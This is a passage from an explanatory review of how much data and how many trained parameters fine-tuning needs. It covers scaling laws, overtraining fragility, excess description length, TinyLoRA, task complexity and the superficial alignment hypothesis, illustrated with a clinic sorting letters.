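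The form of the law is also uncertain. An alternative adds separate terms for *X* and *D_F* instead of multiplying them. Multiplying gave better predictions for German when model size varied, but adding gave slightly better average predictions in all three comparisons on summarising. The fitted minimum loss, *E*, for summarising was 0.98 with full fine-tuning, 0.2 with LoRA and almost zero with prompt tuning. Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, so its minimum loss shouldn't be five times higher, and the difference is probably an artefact of the fit. The team attribute the poor predictions for the largest English–Chinese model to having only four smaller sizes to fit and to the largest model's unstable pre-training.

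### The transfer gap

Would a model that had trained for longer need less fine-tuning data? Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested this with EleutherAI's Pythia 2.8B, which comes with copies of the weights saved throughout pre-training. He fine-tuned fifteen of these copies on ten amounts of data from each of five sources, 750 runs in all, and fitted this law, again with renamed exponents:

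Loss = (*A* · *p*^−*a* + *G*) · *D_F*^−*b* + *E*

Here *p* is the number of pre-training steps. As *p* grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero and leaves *G*, the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss due to *G*. The last column below comes from putting Pythia's full 143,000 steps into each fitted formula.

| Fine-tuning data | Gap *G* | Exponent *b* | Remaining loss *E* | Share of reducible loss that unlimited pre-training would remove |
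|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 7% |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 2% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 20% |

The encyclopedia describes people in a fantasy world generated by a computer simulation, so no amount of ordinary text could teach a model about them. It has the largest gap, and by the end of pre-training almost all of the reducible loss depended on fine-tuning data. Barnett concludes that money is better spent on task examples when the gap is large and on pre-training when it is small. Ordinary text would not teach a model a clinic's private filing rules either, so waiting for a model trained on more of the internet would probably not help much with them.

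The gap doesn't always grow with a task's distance from the pre-training data. The cat genome has a small gap, though DNA has little in common with Pythia's mostly English training data. Barnett expected a large gap and attributes the small one to the high *E*, since most of the sequence looks random to the model and there is little to learn. Fine-tuning on random digits would give a small gap for the same reason. The emails were in Pythia's pre-training data but have a larger gap than mathematics papers that appeared after that data was collected. A small gap can therefore mean that pre-training has covered the task or that the task has little learnable structure, and *E* helps to distinguish the two.

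Barnett's fine-tuning sets held only 10 to 1,100 tokens (words or word fragments), less than two pages of text, so his fits cover much less data than most people would fine-tune on. Measuring a gap takes little compute, since the whole study used less than a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. He suspects that larger models have smaller gaps but did not test this.

### When more pre-training makes things worse

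In both of these laws, more pre-training can only lower the loss, but Hernandez and colleagues had already found an exception. When they had more than 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better from random weights than after pre-training on text. The pre-trained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use well. They call this ossification. They had done little tuning for this case and thought that large models might behave differently. Ossification requires so much task data that it is unlikely to affect someone with a few hundred labels.

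Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after ordinary fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pre-training and trained each to follow instructions. Before this step, the copies that had trained longer were better. Afterwards, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance matched that of a copy with half its pre-training.

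To find out why, they pre-trained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pre-training, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later the reverse is true, so the loss after adding noise first falls and then rises as pre-training continues. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate limits the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

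Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, which they also tested up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, but the larger one reached only about 430. Llama 3 8B, the sort of model the clinic might use, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, which nobody has shown, Llama 3 8B is fairly close to that point.

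Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put much of the blame on how pre-training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and this leaves the model "sharper", which means that small changes to its weights alter its predictions more. SmolLM3-3B trained at a constant rate for most of its pre-training. Its sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply, and the amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Every one of Springer and colleagues' small models had its rate lowered to zero, and those that had trained for longer were still more fragile, so the length of training may matter too. (Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, which makes the two hard to separate.)

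A result in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) supports the learning-rate explanation. Restarting at a higher rate undid some of the benefit of the final slow phase, even when the "fine-tuning" data were just more pre-training data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) adds separate evidence of fragility. In several language models, longer pre-training made fine-tuning outcomes more sensitive to tiny disturbances during the process.

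Rofin and colleagues advise fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns the task well. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the harm by switching gradually from pre-training data to task data, but most people who download a model don't have its pre-training data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the pre-training, which only the model's developer can do.

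### Example length and repetition

Most of these laws represent fine-tuning data as a single number. In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) asked whether many short examples teach a model more than fewer long ones with the same total length. On a dataset for detecting gender bias, models with up to a billion parameters averaged 29.4% accuracy with about 455 short examples and 27.8% with about 171 long ones. Their formula predicts accuracy from model size and "volume", the number of examples times their average length. But volume is the total number of tokens, so with one set of constants the formula predicts the same accuracy for both datasets. The evidence for any effect of example length is also weak. The data contain four passages of one class for every one of the other, so always choosing the more common class would score about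 80% on similarly divided test data, far above both averages.

Repetition has a larger effect, though two teams reached opposite conclusions about it. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. With the number of training updates fixed at 51,200, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% after one pass through 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. Much of the difference came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which it did for 24% of them after one pass and about 89% after 32.

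On O'Neill and colleagues' business tasks, loss on unseen examples began to rise after about two passes, and output quality did not improve. Adding new examples lowered the loss, but two passes remained about the limit. Neither team explains why their results differ. One reason may be that a reasoning model has to learn to produce thousands of tokens in order and then stop, while many business tasks need much shorter outputs. Too much repetition also hurt performance in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, where the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128. A clinic whose model outputs a single category should probably start with one or two passes and use more only if accuracy keeps rising on labelled letters kept out of training.

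### Search, images and chemistry

The most careful recent test of a fine-tuning law comes from search engines. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, to match queries to passages. They used between 5,000 and 320,000 labelled pairs and let each of the 35 runs continue until its loss had passed its lowest point. That lowest loss fits:

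Lowest loss = 100.3 · *N*^−0.161 · *U*^−0.206

*U* is the number of different examples, however often the model sees each one. Fu and Zhan then fitted the law to only the three smallest models with up to 80,000 pairs. It predicted the results of the two larger models at 160,000 and 320,000 pairs with an average error of 4.5%. They also estimate that, for a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute, moving to a larger pre-trained model reduces loss about 1.5 times as efficiently as adding data. The estimate leaves out the price of labels, which would favour the larger model even more, and the cost of running that model afterwards.

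In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data had the largest effect on performance after fine-tuning, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found model size more important than pre-training data.

*Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studied models that predict the energies of materials and the forces on their atoms. The researchers pre-trained a model on plentiful calculations that took less compute, then fine-tuned it on scarce, more accurate ones. Fine-tuning on 1,000 accurate calculations gave better results than training a model from scratch on more than 10,000. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that this advantage would disappear at about 720,000 accurate calculations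 for energies and 317,000 for forces. As with Python, pre-training helps most when task data are scarce.

### Lower loss does not always mean better answers

A scaling law can predict loss very well and still predict accuracy poorly. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct output, whereas accuracy depends only on which output the model ranks first. If a model that sorts letters into folders raises its probability for the correct folder from 60% to 90%, its loss on that letter falls by about four-fifths, but the letter goes into the same folder.

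How closely loss is related to performance depends on the task. In Fu and Zhan's experiments, lower loss went with better search results, with correlations of −0.98 or stronger. O'Neill and colleagues found weaker rank correlations, between −0.38 and −0.88, within a single model, dataset and tuning method. In Zhang and colleagues' translation experiments, the correlation was often stronger than −0.95, but it was only −0.18 for full fine-tuning of German models of different sizes. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, loss on unseen examples kept rising while accuracy improved, so stopping training at the lowest loss would have produced a much worse model.

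### Measuring the constants again for each task

The exponent for fine-tuning data varies so much between tasks that a value measured on one is nearly useless for another. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data, which is about 29 times with Fu and Zhan's exponent, about 100 times with Zhang and colleagues' exponent for full fine-tuning on German, and well over 100,000 times with Barnett's for mathematics papers. O'Neill and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained between 56% and 87% of the variation in final loss, far more than the learning rate or batch size. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on effective data transferred, fits separate constants for every subject area.

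Many recent open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear which parameter count to use in a scaling law. O'Neill and colleagues tested three such models and found that the geometric mean of the total and active counts roughly matched the size of an ordinary model with the same loss after fine-tuning. For example, one model has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion per token, which gives a geometric mean of about 10 billion. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion.

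Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the available data to see how the loss changes, which takes little compute and helps decide whether to collect more. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the early part of the loss curve can have a different shape, which an ordinary power law doesn't fit. A small test that ends within this early phase could give the wrong slope. They added a term for how much task data pre-training is equivalent to, and the corrected law fitted their experiments much better.

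If the clinic labelled 400 letters, it could measure about four points on its own curve. Because four points are few for fitting a formula with three constants, the fit might help the clinic decide whether to label another few hundred letters, but it could not reliably predict performance with ten thousand.

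## Drawing out existing abilities versus teaching new ones

The number of labels a task needs depends largely on what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model has but doesn't show, which is called elicitation, or teach it an ability it lacks. The clinic's model was probably trained on thousands of messages asking for more tablets, so a few labelled letters may be enough to get it to label these requests "refill". But if the clinic files requests for sick notes under "referral", a habit left over from an old computer system, the model can learn that rule only from the clinic's labels.

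A model may score low on a task before training only because it gives answers in the wrong form, so its initial accuracy isn't enough to tell whether training must teach a new ability or draw out an existing one. This could explain why Je and Raffel's model needed far fewer examples to learn temporal sequences than to learn to track shuffled objects, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was similar before training. They didn't test this explanation.

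### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model learns from its labels in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, recording that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 2 bits at 25% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. This is the model's loss on the label, expressed in bits. The calculation goes as follows:

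1. Before the model trains on the first example, a program records how many bits its label costs.
2. The model trains on that example, which changes its weights.
3. The program records the cost of the next label under the new weights, the model trains on it, and so on through the dataset. The program adds up all the costs.
4. Training finishes, after more passes through the data if necessary. The program then measures the average cost per label on unseen test examples.
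5. It multiplies that average by the number of training examples, *n*, and subtracts the result from the total in step 3.

As a formula:

Excess description length = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *n* · *L*test

Here ℓ is the loss on label *yᵢ* given input *xᵢ*, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights just before it trains on that example, and *L*test is the final average loss on unseen examples.

Suppose the clinic trains on four letters whose labels take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, meaning that the model gave the right folders probabilities of 25%, 50%, 71% and 71%. The total is 4 bits. If the finished model needs 0.5 bits per unseen letter, it would need 2 bits for four letters, so the excess description length is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The first label contributes 1.5 of these bits and the second 0.5. The last two contribute nothing because the model had already reached its final performance by then.

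Donoway and colleagues explain the subtraction with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with the same model and the same letters. Only Alice has the labels. Instead of sending Bob her trained weights, which might take billions of bits, she can send him the labels. She encodes each label using the current model's predictions, so a label the model expects takes very few bits, and then they both train on it. After four labels and 4 bits, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. Encoding four more labels with that model would still take 2 bits, so 2 of the 4 bits Alice sent described details the model can't predict, and the other 2 improved the model.

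Calculating excess description length requires only a test set and the losses from the first pass through the training data, which training software normally records. The result depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between tasks need to use the same one. For example, a learning rate that is too low can lead to the same final model but a larger excess description length, because the model predicts badly for longer during training. The figure can be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at predicting new examples.

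### Random labels and revealing ones

Now suppose someone assigns the clinic's letters to four folders at random. A model can do no better than giving each folder a probability of 25%, so each label takes 2 bits to encode and four labels take 8. With enough passes the model could memorize where those four letters went, but this wouldn't help with a fifth letter, whose label would still take 2 bits. The excess description length is 8 − 4 × 2 = 0. Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels in their experiments and found a value close to zero, however much they trained the model. The measure therefore excludes memorization that doesn't help with new examples.

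At the other extreme, a single label can sometimes rule out many possibilities. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight filing schemes, seven of which put a certain letter under "refill" and one under "question". The model then gives "question" a probability of one in eight, so if that is the label, it takes 3 bits to encode and rules out seven schemes. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation works this way, with one example showing the model which of several abilities to use.

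Such surprises are rare, however. Seven schemes in eight predict "refill", so the label for this letter carries 0.54 bits on average. A label can't, on average, resolve more uncertainty than there was about the label itself, so a choice between two labels never carries more than one bit on average, although one passage in the paper suggests that it can. A single example with a longer output, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem that contains hundreds of tokens, can carry far more information than one sorted letter.

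Excess description length is also an average over all the inputs a model receives. If a rule saves 2 bits but applies to only one letter in fifty, it contributes about 0.04 bits per letter. The figure could therefore be low even if the model has improved in an important way on rare cases, such as letters that describe an emergency.

### How the two kinds of learning look in the data

In elicitation, the first few examples provide most of the useful information, so the average excess description length per example falls as the dataset grows. In teaching, it can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of *K* separate rules, where each example shows one rule at random and one example is enough to learn it. If knowing a rule saves Δ bits each time it applies, the expected value after *n* examples is:

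Excess description length ≈ *K*Δ · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 20 private filing rules worth 2 bits each, the total approaches 40 bits. The average per letter rises until about the 36th letter, when the letters have covered roughly 83% of the rules, and then falls because most new letters repeat rules the model has already learned. Early letters contribute little to the average because a model that has learned only three of the 20 rules still does badly on most of the test set.

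Learning the format of an answer can hide this pattern. A model that must begin every answer with a set phrase learns the phrase almost immediately, which makes the start of training look like elicitation even if the rest is teaching. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer, which for the clinic is the name of the folder.

The two patterns appeared in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most persuasive experiment, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and reduced the information threshold by a factor of between 10 and 100. Because the experiment directly changed the model's prior knowledge, it is better evidence than a comparison of tasks that might differ in other ways.

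*Bits That Count*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the measurements to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example gave a model a large share of its maximum performance. These measurements can also predict when a LoRA adapter is too small to match full fine-tuning.

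If a model already has an ability, people may not need to supply labels to draw it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that training without human labels matched or beat training with them on a range of tasks, including turning a base model into a general-purpose assistant. This method wouldn't teach a model where a clinic files its sick notes, because the model doesn't already contain that information.

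### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to tell elicitation from teaching is to limit how much of the model can change. If training only a few parameters is enough for a model to do a task well, nearly everything it needs must already be in the weights that stayed fixed.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried this on models much smaller than today's. They trained *d* numbers and used a fixed random projection to convert them into changes to all of a model's weights. They estimated a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest *d* that gave 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has several hundred million parameters, the estimate was 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 for judging whether two questions do. The second task had about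 a hundred times as many training examples as the first, but its intrinsic dimension was less than four times as large.

They also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa and repeated the measurement during pre-training. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily, although the model wasn't trained on those tasks. Larger models generally had lower values too. However, the 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%. Guessing would score 50% if the two answers were equally common, so the target requires only about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's gain over guessing.

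*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, applies a stricter test to modern models by measuring the share of the performance gap between the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned models that training closes. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, though less on some tasks. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Between these points, the share closed follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, so the last few percent of the gain needs many more parameters than the first half.

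Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went even lower using reinforcement learning. LoRA at its smallest setting still trains about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix *W* as follows:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *vᵤPᵤ*)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the two directions in which the original matrix has its strongest effect, and each *P* is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *vᵤ*. If every layer shares them, a model can have as few as one trained parameter.

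Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after reinforcement learning that trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes). With 120 parameters it scored 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning giving the model less information but a cleaner signal. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task. A worked solution contains many bits, and the model has to learn the solution's phrasing along with the mathematics, which uses up the capacity of a very small adapter.

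It's hard to tell how much the 13 parameters improved the model. The paper's text gives the model's accuracy before training as 76%, but the results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one, so the gain could be 15 points or about 4. Across six mathematics tests, the table lists an average accuracy of 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from an earlier project that trained base models, so they may not apply to the instruction-following version.

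A later study, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), supports that suspicion. The team trained adapters of this kind on ten models. On the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, even a LoRA adapter gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500, while Morris and colleagues' table shows a gain of 10 points from 13 parameters. The two teams used different limits on answer length, which may account for part of the difference.

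Reinforcement learning with four trained parameters raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points, 256 parameters raised it by 16.9, and a LoRA adapter with 81 million raised it by 28.5. But Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B never gained more than 1.9 points with up to four trained parameters. Morris and colleagues had also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. They mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, as Wu and colleagues' results also suggest.

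Very small adapters work well on mathematics with one family of models, but nobody has shown that they work as well on other tasks or with other model families. Morris and colleagues suggest that the 13 parameters may mostly teach the model to write longer answers, which is known to improve accuracy on mathematics. Wang and Heckel's results on task familiarity are consistent with this.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 13-parameter adapter could hold about 26 bits, slightly less than an eight-digit telephone number requires. The estimate is for whole models, so applying it to adapters is rough, but a clinic clearly couldn't use an adapter this small to teach a model its staff directory.

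### Task complexity

Counting parameters makes it hard to compare fine-tuning with prompting, which trains none. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put every method on the same scale by asking how long a computer program for the task has to be. The complexity of a task *T* at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

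*C*(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

A program that sorts letters from scratch would have to contain all the knowledge of English and medicine that the task requires. A program that can read a model's weights θ may be far shorter, and its minimum length is *C*(*T*, δ | θ). The difference between the two minimum lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that level of performance.

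The team wrote the programs in Python and measured each one's size as the script plus any data or trained weights it needed, excluding standard software libraries. They tried three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with a few examples. The second contains a small training set and fine-tunes the model on it before answering. The third contains a finished LoRA adapter. The first two compress their text using the model's own predictions, so sentences the model predicts well take up very few bits.

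The second kind of program closely resembles Alice's messages to Bob, because it decodes each batch with the current model and then trains on it. However, it must also contain the inputs, which Bob already had, and its length includes details that the final model can't predict, which excess description length subtracts. So program lengths and excess description lengths for the same task can't be compared.

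These are some of the results for base models:

| Model | Task | Program length | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | English to French translation | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | About 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million bits | 68.5%, its best |
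| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits | 58.4%, its best |

Before adaptation, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% is 545 bytes (4,360 bits) long, and most of that is probably code. The shortest programs usually consisted of a compressed prompt and a 3,704-bit script. If this one did too, its compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits.

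Higher performance can require much longer programs. Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits. SmolLM3-3B's best score required 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes), roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. In general, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

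Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on SmolLM3-3B and Olmo3-7B with random weights and after post-training, the fine-tuning that developers do before release. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, it reached 67.6% with a program of 5 million bits. After post-training, the program could be about 500 times shorter, since performance hardly improved beyond about 10,000 bits. For SmolLM3-3B, post-training cut the program length by a factor of about 5 million and raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

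The developers of both models had included training examples from GSM8K and the instruction-following test in post-training, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, somebody adapting a model to a task like those its developer trained it on should usually start from the post-trained version, since the developer has already drawn out most of the relevant ability. Starting from that version would help much less with the clinic's sick notes.

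### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results are relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into an assistant with 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means training a model to be a helpful assistant, not the wider problem of making AI systems safe.

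Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to models adapted with few examples or by training few parameters, and to base models that behaved similarly with only a well-designed prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also cites work in which base and post-trained models chose nearly identical words, differing mostly in stylistic words such as those that link sentences. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see all of these as ways of finding a short program. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that a short program with access to a pre-trained model can reach high performance on many complex and useful tasks.

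Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx argued in 2024 that if a model already had the knowledge for a task, a few examples should bring it close to its best performance. They found that models kept improving on many tasks with much more fine-tuning, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Lambert made a similar argument in a 2025 text on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the objection fails to separate two levels of performance. A short program may be enough to reach 72% on GSM8K even if the last few points need a great deal of information, so their definition includes a performance target.

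That reply answers the objection only by weakening the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high its score, to support the hypothesis, and without such limits it's hard to see what result would refute it. Olmo3-32B's 545 bytes look like good evidence for it, while SmolLM3-3B's 6 gigabytes look like evidence against it. The critics' point still holds for people with a specific task, because if the clinic needs 95% accuracy, easily reaching 80% doesn't help much.

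Chen and colleagues (2025) made a different objection. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can do after training only its final layer, which converts its internal calculations into words. This training wasn't enough for good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning changes more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it produced long programs and low accuracy, while other methods produced shorter programs and higher accuracy. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the final layer alone can bring out. Their reply is stronger here because the shorter programs show directly that far less information was enough, and a model may need changes in many layers that take few bits to describe.

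The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a LoRA adapter with less than half a percent of a model's parameters on the outputs of a version trained with full reinforcement learning, using 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapter matched that version's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all four pairs of models. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among things the base model can already do. This is plausible for those two tests, but the result might differ on a task where the base model almost never succeeds.

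### What a low number of bits leaves out

These figures for program length and trained parameters are all upper bounds. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so a measured length of 4,358 bits shows that a program of that length exists, but there could be a much shorter one. Tests can therefore show that a model has a hidden ability, but not that it lacks one. A task that seems to need teaching may have a good prompt that nobody has tried. Nobody can yet calculate how much information a model contains about a task either, because that requires the length of the shortest program that performs the task without the model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no practical way to estimate it.

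An adaptation that can be described in few bits can still require many FLOP. A program that contains a compressed training set is short, but it has to fine-tune the model before it can answer anything, and its length doesn't reflect that computation. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with one to four parameters typically required the models to generate 101,000 answers. The algorithm also had to calculate gradients through billions of frozen weights to adjust those parameters.

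Kulkarni and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using Bayesian optimisation, which tries different parameter values, measures the accuracy of each, and uses the results to choose what to try next. It needs no gradients. For the same number of answers, it used about 30% as much compute as reinforcement learning, and it passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average. However, reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and Bayesian optimisation did worse than reinforcement learning with 64 or more parameters.

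Finding a short program can also take a lot of data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not what they did to produce it. They trained their GSM8K adapters on a set of 395,000 examples, none of which are in the programs. Morris and colleagues trained their 13 parameters for GSM8K on about 7,500 problems, making three passes with four attempts at each problem per pass, or roughly 90,000 attempts in total. The adapter in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* needed only 100 problems, but the model it copied had to be trained first.

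A short prompt can be just as hard to find. The clinic might find one that makes its model sort letters perfectly, but staff would need enough labelled letters to distinguish it from one that did well on the first twenty by chance. Once someone has found a short program, however, others can easily copy it. Thirteen numbers fit in 26 bytes, and anyone with the same released model and the same fixed random matrices can use them without repeating the search.

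## How many labelled examples different kinds of task need

The clinic can't work out how many letters to label just from knowing that a task takes few bits to describe. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model on a known number of examples and compared it with the unadapted model, or with one trained on more data. The training sets in these experiments range from a single mathematics problem to billions of words of generated text.

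### Format and instruction following

Models learn the format of an answer from very few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 100, 1,000 and all 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, and used GPT-4o to sort the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set.

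A general assistant has to handle many kinds of request, so it needs more varied data. The best-known figure, 1,000 examples, comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on that many prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform style. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

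Quality and variety mattered more than quantity. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of a model trained on 2,000 carefully filtered answers half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than that of one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Adding more data of the same kind brought little improvement. But the training set had too few examples of some behaviour. It included only 13 responses to harmful or hostile requests, and the finished model responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

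Preference votes were a poor guide to ability. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples and it scored 14.7% on GSM8K, whereas training it on 1,000 GSM8K problems gave 46.5%. Part of that gap may be due to format, since the GSM8K problems also show the model how to set out its final answer. When GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using *LIMA*'s judging instructions, it preferred the less accurate model on 84.4% of problems and the more accurate one on 0.24%. Someone who judges a fine-tuned model by how well its answers read could stop collecting data far too early. *LIMA* also acknowledges that the people who wrote most of its test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts, so the test may have resembled the training data more closely than real requests would.

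Sorting text into categories can take anywhere from a few dozen labels to a few thousand, judging by Je and Raffel's thirty tasks.

### About a thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two teams found that a thousand or fewer worked solutions could make an ordinary instruction-following model much better at competition mathematics. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested their trained models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students.

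Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected a pool of 59,029 questions and used a Google Gemini model to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. They trained on this set and, for comparison, on 1,000 random examples and on the whole pool.

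| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% |

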